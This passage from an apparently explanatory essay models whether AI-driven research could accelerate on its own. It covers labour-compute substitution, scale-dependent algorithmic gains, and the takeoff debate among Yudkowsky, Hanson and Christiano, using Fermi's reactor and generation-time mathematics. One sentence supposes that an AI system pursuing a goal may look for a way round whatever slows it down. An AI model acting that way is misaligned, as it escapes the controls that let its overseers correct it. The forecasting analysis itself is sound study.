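The other calculation counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Each such experiment needs more compute as models grow, so its price rose faster than wages. Wages still fell as a share of spending, which here suggests that companies could not replace experiments with staff. The estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that companies need staff and experiments in fixed proportions.

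These results lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above one, unlimited AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of experiments, and self-sustaining acceleration depends on whether research returns outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below one, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling, and acceleration would continue only if ideas became easier to find as more were discovered. In that case, a human team of constant size could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

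The data are too weak to decide between the two. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would not distort the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. The assumption matters most for the second calculation, because a constant ratio means the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

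Even the 2024 figure is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. They call the findings on how well labour can substitute for compute inconclusive, and propose that companies randomly give some teams more staff and others more compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Neither method would show what happens when AI supplies a thousand times as much labour with the same chips, because companies have tried nothing close to that.

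Better AI might also reduce the computing power needed for experiments by learning more from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain like this speeds up research but doesn't change whether acceleration sustains itself. To change that, the reduction would have to keep growing as AI improved. Some of the largest past improvements were also hard to recognise in small tests.

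### Improvements that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where past gains in efficiency came from. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an older design, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. The total gain was still below 100 times when the researchers included published estimates for improvements they had not tested.

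Much of the missing progress seems to appear only at larger scale. Around 2017 developers began switching from a network design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which most current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If that trend holds up to the amount of compute used in 2023, the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A later change in how developers divided compute between larger models and more data multiplies that gain by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain.

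The larger figures are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the result depends heavily on how quickly the LSTM improves with scale. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning Transformers than LSTMs. But if the pattern is right, part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas comes from using a few old ideas on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger models with one fixed modern design appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't become more efficient at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

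A software explosion on fixed chips could therefore lose one of the main sources of past progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that if algorithms would have improved half as fast with constant training compute, the estimate of r should halve. The central estimate from image recognition would then fall from 1.4 to 0.7, and the forecast would change from accelerating progress to slowing progress. Researchers might find methods suited to small training runs if they had no prospect of larger ones, but the leading companies have not tested this.

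### Progress that comes from data

Better data may account for much of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with different combinations of published designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Using both made it roughly 15 times more efficient over the six years, or about 57 percent a year, so the gains overlapped. The test is biased towards data, because small models have less room to absorb poor text. It also misses a major benefit of the newer designs, which let developers train very large models without training breaking down.

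In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) reached a similar conclusion but saw signs that changes in design and training methods were starting to contribute more. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, earlier estimates mostly left out data quality and dependence on scale.

Whether AI can speed up this work depends on where better data will come from. Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could easily test many ways of filtering text by training small models on the filtered text. But most of the collections that Patel and Han used are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only up to a point.

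AI systems that surpass human experts would also have no human examples good enough to learn from, so they would have to create their own. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. If successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and the lack of human examples makes each one take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so the intervals still shrink. This assumes the slowdown stays at 50 percent. If good examples became harder to create at every step, and this multiplied the original times by 1.5, 2.25 and then 3.4, the intervals would lengthen to 18, 20 and 23 months.

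Forethought describes another obstacle, which it calls a "paradigm tax". Current models learned about the Transformer from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote. A technique that AI invents would have no such material, so a system that matches human researchers on existing methods might fall behind them on methods it invented. Developers could generate new teaching material or find ways for models to learn from fewer examples, but either would take time and compute.

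### Growth spurts and easily checked work

Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that end when another part of the system becomes the limit. A company could go through several such spurts, with slow periods between them. In the training run whose two processes use equal amounts of compute, a tenfold improvement to one process cuts the total from 100 units to 55, a factor of 1.8. If AI then improves the other process tenfold as well, the total falls to 10, a further factor of 5.5. The second improvement is no larger than the first, but it reduces the total by a larger factor because it removes the bottleneck.

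In METR's test on speeding up the training of a small language model, the AI agents made a spurt of progress that soon ran out. Their results came from a single run, so the exact stopping point means little. METR estimated that human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each additional 1 percent of speed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the process to picking apples. An AI system quickly takes everything within its reach, and spending more on the same system yields little else. A more capable successor could reach higher and begin another spurt.

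Spurts of progress are most likely where answers are quick and easy to check. A program can measure in minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but finding out whether a new network design works at full size may require an expensive training run. AI might therefore improve rapidly at optimisation, coding and much of mathematics, but more slowly where success is hard to judge.

Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help improve algorithms "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". The feedback loop can accelerate even if only narrow abilities improve. Suppose the total feedback in algorithm research is 1.2, above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. If each 1 percent gain in efficiency also weakens the effect of further gains on broad abilities by 0.3 percent, the feedback for broad abilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Algorithms then improve at an accelerating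 rate while the growth of broad abilities slows. This difference might not last, because a narrow system could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

### Outrunning the bottlenecks

Bottlenecks lose some of their force when people move to the work that AI cannot do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes this movement in a model of AI research. If AI labour were unlimited and AI could do a share f of the tasks, research output could rise to

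(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

times its level with human researchers alone. With fixed proportions, σ is zero and the formula gives the simple limit of ten when AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370, because researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks and abundant AI work partly makes up for what is still scarce. For a similar reason, Forethought suggests that when AI alone can do as much research as people alone, the two together might achieve ten times as much as people alone.

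AI labour is limited, however, so acceleration in Tadepalli's model sustains itself only if the share of tasks that require people shrinks fast enough and AI also becomes cheaper to run fast enough. If AI gets cheaper but doesn't learn new tasks, the human tasks eventually limit growth. If it learns new tasks but doesn't get cheaper, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more work. When both conditions hold, growth can keep accelerating even though some human work always remains. This answers the claim that an explosion can't happen until the last human task is automated. Davidson and colleagues also find that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks.

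Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate how fast automation spreads. In the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research would cut the share of tasks that only people can do by about 60 percent, for example from 10 percent to 4, which is much faster than the model requires. With a fixed stock of chips, the supply of AI labour would double 1.07 times for each doubling of research, just above the one doubling required, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of the simulations.

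The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so its 49 percent is not an overall probability of an intelligence explosion. The result also depends heavily on how fast AI becomes more efficient. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none accelerated, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli bases the pace of efficiency progress on past estimates, which cover years when training compute was growing quickly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the measured gain required that growth, efficiency would improve more slowly with a fixed supply of chips, and self-sustaining acceleration would be less likely than in the simulations.

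## Whether the change would be sudden or gradual

AI research could cross an exact boundary, beyond which acceleration sustains itself, with or without a visible break in progress. Observers might see progress speed up abruptly on that date, or historians might have to work out the date years later from company records. People who argue over "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff", the usual names for an abrupt and a gradual arrival of very powerful AI, often treat the existence of a boundary and a visible break as a single claim.

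### The first nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a sharp change. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to split another atom. Fermi calculated that k would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile.

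On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 of the pile in place, Fermi's team began pulling out a neutron-absorbing control rod. After each earlier pull, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. By Yudkowsky's account, the neutron multiplication factor, k, was then 1.0006, and at 0.9994 the radiation would have levelled off again.

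At a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations, so a doubling time of two minutes means that a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Fourteen doublings in 28 minutes multiply the number of neutrons by about 16,000. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds that about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Without them, k would be only 0.9946, so the delayed neutrons limited how fast the reaction could grow.

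Yudkowsky writes that if k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. That doubling time looks doubtful because it requires neutron generations shorter than a ten-thousandth of a second, while about a thousandth is typical of graphite reactors. With generations of that typical length, the radiation would have doubled about every second, which would still have left Fermi's team very little time to react.

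Comparing two hypothetical piles shows how visible the boundary is. Each starts with no neutrons and receives one per generation from an outside source. Generations last as long as they did in Chicago.

| Time since the start | Neutrons at k = 0.9994 | Neutrons at k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 265 | 315 |
| 2 minutes | 833 | 1,666 |
| 10 minutes | 1,615 | 51,600 |
| 28 minutes | 1,667 | 27 million |

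As Yudkowsky says, the outcomes of the two piles differ enormously, but for the first half-minute the second pile is less than a fifth ahead of the first. Without Fermi's theory, an observer would have had to wait to tell them apart.

### Where the comparison fails

Yudkowsky says in the 2013 report that he is not arguing by analogy, and he points out several differences. Every fission is much like the last, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and new improvements may be harder to find. The uranium in Fermi's pile hardly ran down in 28 minutes, so k stayed almost constant once the rod stopped moving. In AI research, feedback and difficulty can both change from one model to the next.

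Another difference makes an explosion more likely. Uranium in a reactor does not resist the control rods, but an AI system pursuing a goal, or a company pursuing profit, may look for a way round whatever is slowing it down.

Adding bricks to a pile raises k because a neutron then passes through more uranium before it escapes. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that extra computing power could tip a slowly improving AI over the boundary in the same way. In a business example he gave later, an innovation that costs $1 million and makes every process 1 percent better is well worth buying for a $1 billion company but not for a $10 million one. More hardware could likewise make each software improvement worth more. Yudkowsky saw almost no way to estimate how likely this was. In Burtsev's basic model, extra computing power speeds up progress but doesn't move the system any closer to the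 boundary.

Fermi also had a tested theory that predicted the result to within one layer of bricks. A reader of the 2008 post objected that the story therefore favours whoever has the better model, and that Yudkowsky had not shown where Hanson's model went wrong. Another reader replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson could calculate k for AI, and the reactor example is no reason to think k will be above one.

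### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's other main example is the evolution of human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He wrote in 2008 that this "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, where one more small change made minds far more capable. He also allowed for a cascade, in which each change made the next more useful. For example, skill at predicting others might have led to self-understanding, then language, then politics, which rewarded people who could outwit their rivals.

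The 2013 report uses brain size to argue that better mental "software" must have made additional "hardware" more valuable. The human brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being useful, a more efficient brain could have shrunk to save energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains. Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each step in human evolution took ten times as long as the one before, as strongly diminishing returns would imply.

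Much of the human advantage may come from using language to accumulate knowledge across generations, an ability that a species can gain only once. Yudkowsky answers this objection by arguing that humans may be only just past the threshold, since people pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while AI systems could copy them exactly.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a different reply, which Yudkowsky quotes in a 2021 exchange. Christiano argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so their uselessness is weak evidence about an early AI system that developers have made as useful as they can. Yudkowsky still maintained that the human case proves something about what designs are possible, because a fairly small change to an ape's brain made physics, chemistry and engineering possible together.

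That inference is reasonable, but it rests on one case, and that case involves a different kind of threshold. Natural selection changed the brain under roughly steady pressure, and apes did not redesign themselves. The example therefore shows how a small change in design might produce a large change in ability, but not what happens when the improved mind takes over the designing.

### The narrow path between stalling and exploding

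Yudkowsky argues on mathematical grounds that gradual change is unlikely. When a system's improvements feed into its own ability to improve, he expects them either to die out or to accelerate explosively. Steady progress at a speed people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow possibility he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole".

A reader objected that growth proportional to the level already reached can happen at any speed, so no special value separates slow from fast. The objection is fair with regard to speed. Yudkowsky is right that exactly geometric growth requires an exact balance, but a system slightly off balance can stay close to geometric growth for many rounds. If each round takes months, people have years to watch the growth.

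In 2013 he restated the idea more precisely as "bottleneck or breakthrough". He argued that a mind that improves itself without outside help either gets stuck or breaks through, except in a possibly narrow range between the two where progress is slow and steady. AI systems do get outside help, because company staff supply ideas, chips and corrections in every round. A system that would get stuck alone can therefore keep contributing while its successors become more capable. METR's experiment on speeding up a small training run fits this account, since unaided agents soon stopped finding improvements.

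Yudkowsky also expected the explosion to begin later than AI's first contribution, once AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a leading textbook. In the 2013 report, he was unsure whether going from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence would take years, months, days or seconds.

### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post that recounts the dispute. In his view, people improve many technologies over decades, and each one gives others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. He expected no single AI system to contribute more than a small part of the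 overall progress.

A reader of *Recursion Magic*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, contrasted the reactor with an economy. If all office workers had to spend their time on better computer tools, the reader argued, a 10 percent gain in productivity might be enough to start a chain reaction. But in an economy, unlike in a reactor, people can choose what to do with the gain, and they use most of it for other things.

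Yudkowsky accepted that knowledge spreads. China's economy was then growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. But chimpanzees could not copy human genes, so they fell further behind as humans evolved. He expected AI to resemble human evolution, with one project keeping its discoveries and pulling ahead. He granted, however, that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing ideas, and this moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

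How far a leading project gets ahead depends on whether its improvements produce gains faster than they spread to rivals. If AI capability doubles every year, a project one month ahead of its rivals is about 6 percent better. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes it about 20 times better. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest before progress becomes very fast.

Spreading the gains also doesn't rule out a boundary. In Burtsev's model, sharing can take the whole field past the boundary even if several laboratories each remain below it. Hanson's gradual change could still lead to fast growth. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 forecast in which Hanson expected the world economy's doubling time to eventually fall to between a month and a year.

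### Christiano's slightly worse AI

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. Before extremely capable AI exists, there will be AI that is a little less capable, and it will already have transformed the world almost as much. By the same reasoning, systems that are mediocre at improving AI will arrive before excellent ones and will already have sped up progress.

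Under the test he proposed, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for past periods that failed Christiano's test for gradual change, in which world output doubled over some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution passed the test. The two exceptions show that gradual change isn't guaranteed, though they depend on very rough estimates of prehistoric output.

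The test can also misclassify gradual technical progress as a sudden change, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI produces 1 percent of world output, and its output grows tenfold every year while the rest stays the same. Total output goes from 100 to 109, then 199, then 1,099. It more than quintuples in the third year without a four-year doubling beforehand, even though AI's growth rate stays constant.

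In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's order of events but denied that it would give much warning. He wrote that an almost critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, but "one hour earlier". He guessed that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might come a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology would have close to 95 percent of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. Laws and bureaucracy could also hold back the economic effects of weaker AI, since a vaccine that AI designed in an hour would still have to wait for approval. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly ended the world.

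Both men therefore accept Christiano's premise that worse versions come first. They disagree about how much earlier those versions would come and how much those versions would achieve in that time.

### An exact boundary with a smooth crossing

Burtsev shows mathematically why the boundary could be exact and still hard to see. When a laboratory gains a small lead over the path it would otherwise have followed, the lead shrinks if his reproduction number is below one and grows if it is above one. Near the boundary, the lead's growth rate is approximately:

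d × (R − 1) / (1 + d × R × τ)

R is the reproduction number, d is the share of the lead that increasing difficulty would remove in a year, and τ is the number of years before an improvement appears in a successor. As R rises past one, the growth rate goes from slightly negative to slightly positive without a jump.

In the scenario that Burtsev calls "weak supercritical", because it passes the boundary only slightly, R peaks at about 1.06, when d is about 0.1 and the delay is half a year. The formula then gives a growth rate of roughly half a percent a year. If conditions stayed the same, the lead would take more than a century to double, so nobody could tell from its size that AI research had crossed the boundary.

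Fermi's pile was much closer to its boundary, but the crossing still became obvious within minutes because the pile went through so many generations in that time. At k = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, which the pile completed in two minutes. With half a year per generation, it would take nearly 580 years. Yudkowsky's point about 0.9994 and 1.0006 is correct for both the pile and AI progress, but growth is sudden only if generations are very short or feedback is far above the boundary.

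Burtsev's formula leaves part of the dispute unresolved because it describes what happens when feedback changes slowly. In his simulations, he assumes that the share of each gain reaching the next model rises smoothly with capability. If a new design suddenly doubled the strength of feedback, as Yudkowsky's missing gear might, R could jump from well below one to well above it. Even without a jump, going from AGI to ASI takes less than six months in Burtsev's strongest scenario.

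How abruptly feedback strengthens may depend on when AI gains each research skill. *The Low Hanging Fruit of AI Self Improvement* describes these skills as a series of overlapping S-shaped curves, one for each type of work. In each, AI is at first too weak to help, then brings large returns, and finally runs short of improvements. Feedback would strengthen in stages if AI learned to write code, choose experiments and invent training methods several years apart, but in one abrupt rise if it learned all three together.

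### Which disagreements are real

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) separates five questions that people often run together:

- **Suddenness:** how long does the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress take?
- **Initial speed-up:** how much faster is progress just after the shift than just before it?
- **Acceleration:** does AI-driven progress then keep getting faster?
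- **Peak rate:** how fast can it eventually become?
- **Plateau:** how far can it go before it reaches physical limits?

If AI eventually makes research ten times as fast, the increase could come within a month or through a 26 percent rise every year for ten years. In either case, progress might or might not accelerate afterwards.

Human population growth accelerated without a sudden start. In Forethought's figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings. Each doubling was faster than the last, but the first two took so long that nobody living through them could have noticed the acceleration.

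Forethought puts the chance that AI-driven progress would accelerate at about 50 percent if AI improves only software, 75 percent if it also improves chip designs, and 90 percent if it also automates chip production. These rough judgements leave out regulation and other human limits. They also apply only after AI has taken over the work, so a reader could accept all of them and still agree with Christiano about how sudden the change would be.

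Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano disagree about how sudden the change would be and whether one project would leave the others behind. They disagree much less about the peak rate, since all three take seriously a future in which the world economy doubles within a year. A further group of sceptics doubts that progress would accelerate in this way. *Lossy self-improvement*, for example, accepts that AI already improves AI but argues that this won't lead to a fast takeoff.

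The pattern that Amdahl's law predicts partly fits both sides. Automation advances steadily, as Christiano expects, but most of the speed-up comes in a steep rise near the end, as AI takes over the last slow tasks.

### What each side would expect to see

| | Before AI can do AI research alone | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Systems that get stuck without human help, and little effect on world output | One project pulls far ahead, possibly within days |
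| Hanson | Many projects that borrow from one another, with small leads | Growth rises across the whole economy |
| Christiano | Mediocre AI researchers that already speed up progress | Faster progress that continues an acceleration already under way |

AI assistance has grown gradually since 2024, from completing lines of code to running experiments under human direction, and staff at AI companies report large gains in output. Christiano predicted this order of events. If coding agents count as mediocre self-improvers, this is also evidence against Yudkowsky's guess of a month or an hour, because they have been in use for far longer than a month and no company has yet reported a system that builds its successor alone. Yudkowsky could answer that they do not count and that the period he meant starts only when AI can do AI theory. His forecast could then still be right, but years of useful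 AI contributions would have come before the supposed break.

The evidence on Hanson's view is mixed. *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating their hold on the best models, a more concentrated field than Hanson's economy of many small contributors. But no single project has left all its rivals far behind, as Yudkowsky expected one to do.

World output is the least useful evidence for deciding between the two sides. It is still growing far more slowly than 19 percent a year, as Christiano would expect early in a slow takeoff and Yudkowsky would expect right up until a fast one.

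Researchers also can't tell from gradual assistance which side of Burtsev's boundary AI research is on, because growth looks much the same just below and just above it. To find out, they would have to compare successive models and check whether an equal improvement in AI now brings a larger gain in research than it did one generation earlier. Burtsev thinks this change might be measurable before the most visible acceleration begins.

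## How long each generation takes

Comparing successive models shows how much each generation improves on the last, but not how long each generation takes. If every model is twice as good as the one before, ten generations bring a roughly thousandfold improvement. That takes ten years if each generation lasts a year, and ten weeks if each lasts a week. Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long an improvement in AI takes to lead to a better successor. He borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and thinks generation time has been neglected in models of recursive self-improvement.

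### Faster computers that design faster computers

In the best-known example, the researchers are AIs that run on the chips they design. Each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of their own thinking time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After each doubling, the time left until the end of year four equals the time that doubling took, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years.

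The series comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. Chalmers and Ord both credit the idea behind it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who used different figures. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this pace would rise in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Costs would therefore halve every two years once AI matched the whole human field.

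In Solomonoff's equations, how soon AI research capacity becomes infinite depends on spending. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting prices, as much capacity as the entire human field has, it takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought research capacity would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years of the second case.

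Both versions assume that every part of a generation speeds up along with the researchers. If each generation of chips also needs one month of factory work, which faster thinking can't shorten, Yudkowsky's doublings take 25, 13, 7 and 4 months. At the end of year four, when the original series reaches infinity, the chips are only eight times as fast as at the start. Progress eventually approaches a doubling every month, or about 4,000-fold a year, but the speed of the chips is still finite on every date.

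### What it takes to reach infinity

Ord proves a general version of this result. He treats AI progress as recurrence-like growth, in which each level depends on the one before, and gives every step a length in calendar time. If all the steps have the same length, only a finite number of them can end before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total progress by that date is finite, however fast the additions grow. The same reasoning applies if the steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even one second.

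The earlier recurrence with an exponent of 2 shows how much the length of a step matters. The level starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate of half its square. The rows differ only in how often the level feeds back into that rate.

| How often gains feed back | Level after two years |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 2.6 |
| Once a month | 10.8 |
| Continuously | Infinite |

The singularity in the last row comes from compounding the gains infinitely often, which no real development process can do at a fixed pace.

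Infinity becomes possible if generations keep getting shorter without limit. Ord's theorem gives two necessary conditions: the generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations end before any given date, and the previous argument applies. If the gains have a finite total, the level has a ceiling. When both conditions hold, all the generations end before some fixed date. The gains pass any given level after finitely many generations, and therefore before that date, so the level grows without bound as the date approaches.

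Shrinking towards zero is not enough to meet the first condition. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years, so that the generations last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. Grouping the terms shows that the total has no limit:

1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + …

Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years. The total time is then 1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + …, which grows without limit because each bracket adds at least a half. The first bracket has two terms of at least a quarter, the second has four of at least an eighth, and so on. If the nth generation instead takes 1/2ⁿ years, the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds one year.

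| Generations completed | Years taken at 1/n | Years taken at 1/2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | Just under 1 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | Just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | Just under 1 |

By the end of the middle column, a generation takes about half a minute, but the process still does not approach infinity at any particular date.

Ord uses two extreme cases to show that neither condition can make up for the other. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n and each generation multiplies the level A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, the level reaches a 620-digit number after four generations, or about two years, but there is no singularity. In the second, generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to the level. The level rises from 1 to about 3 in the first two years and reaches infinity after roughly a century. The first process is far more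 worrying over the next decade, so the presence of a singularity in a model is a poor measure of danger.

### Why doubling time is a different measure

Forecasters more often report doubling time, which combines the length of a generation with the size of its gain. In Ord's example, a one-second loop that doubles capability and a two-second loop that quadruples it have the same doubling time.

This makes doubling time a bad guide to whether growth will reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose every generation takes exactly two years, and successive generations improve AI by factors of 2, 4 and 16. The average doubling times are two years, one year and six months, as in Yudkowsky's example. In his series, however, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so growth reaches infinity at the end of year four. With fixed generations, each halving of the doubling time takes another two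 years, and AI is only eight times as good at the end of year four.

Growth of this kind is faster than any exponential but stays finite. Ord finds that it is the usual result of strong feedback once a model includes the length of the loop. Continuous models can also produce it, as the roboticist Hans Moravec found more than twenty years earlier. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he started with a quantity x whose growth rate is x × (1 + log x), and then squared the part in brackets.

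| Time | With 1 + log x | With (1 + log x)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 8,100 |
| 1 | 5.6 | Infinite |

The two curves differ by less than 1 percent at time 0.1, although only one of them has a singularity.

### A speed limit on amplification

A delay also limits how fast feedback can amplify a finite gain. In Burtsev's model, when a laboratory is slightly ahead of its expected path, increasing difficulty shrinks the lead in proportion to its current size. Feedback adds to the lead in proportion to its size one delay earlier, because the AI now doing the research dates from then.

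Suppose the reproduction number, which compares feedback with increasing difficulty, is 1.5 and the delay is six months. If the lead had more than multiplied by 1.5 in the past six months, the loss on today's larger lead would outweigh the feedback from the earlier, smaller one, and the lead would start to shrink. It therefore can't keep growing faster than 1.5-fold every six months, or 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold a year. In general:

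maximum growth rate of a lead = ln(R) / τ

Here R is the reproduction number, τ is the delay and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the growth rate is ln(1.5)/0.5, or about 0.81 a year, and continuous growth at that rate also gives a factor of 2.25 a year.

More research brings the lead closer to this limit but can't push it past the limit. The first row below assumes that difficulty alone would shrink the lead by 10 percent a year.

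| Pace of research | Growth of the lead in a year |
|---|---|
| Starting pace | 1.05-fold |
| 10 times faster | 1.34-fold |
| 100 times faster | 1.97-fold |
| 1,000 times faster | 2.21-fold |
| No limit | 2.25-fold |

Cutting the delay to three months would raise the limit to 1.5⁴, or about 5-fold a year. No amount of extra research could achieve that at the old delay. At some point, a company that wanted to amplify its gains faster would do better to shorten its development cycle than to buy more chips.

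The limit applies to a small lead while conditions stay roughly constant. It does not cap AI capability at 2.25 times its present level after a year, because more research also speeds up progress along the expected path, and Burtsev's capability scale is logarithmic.

A separate model gives the same rate for capability as a whole. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed delay before each improvement helps with research, and proved that any such delay, however short, removes the singularity from their equations. In the long run, the logarithm of software efficiency grows by a factor of r over each delay period, where r is the returns to research in Forethought's sense. With their illustrative r of about 1.39 and a six-month delay, the logarithm would almost double each year. Software already a million times as efficient as today's would reach about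 300 billion times today's efficiency a year later.

### Loops of seconds, months and years

AI development contains many feedback loops of very different lengths. The times below draw on Ord and on Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

| What AI improves | Approximate time for one trip |
|---|---|
| The software around a fixed model | Seconds, for the shortest loops |
| A trained model, through fine-tuning | Days to months |
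| A new model, through pretraining | About three months for the training run |
| Chip designs | Many months, to adapt factories and print a stock of chips |
| The number of chip factories | Years |
| The machines that print chips | Up to decades, for a new kind of machine |

The shortest loops can repeat thousands of times while a developer trains one new model. Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly, because they affect only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research.

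Forethought expects companies to start with the improvements that have the shortest delays and turn to slower ones as the quick ones run out. Generation time might therefore rise during part of an intelligence explosion, even if each loop gets faster. Companies would also try to shorten the slow loops, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories.

The difference in length affects which feedback loop drives most of the progress. Suppose AI took over research on software and chips on the same day, with a software generation lasting three months and a chip generation lasting 18. Software would go through six generations in the time it took to produce the first better chips. If feedback in software were strong enough to sustain acceleration, most of the progress could happen before those chips arrived. If it were too weak, progress could not keep accelerating until hardware improved.

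### Does retraining set a minimum?

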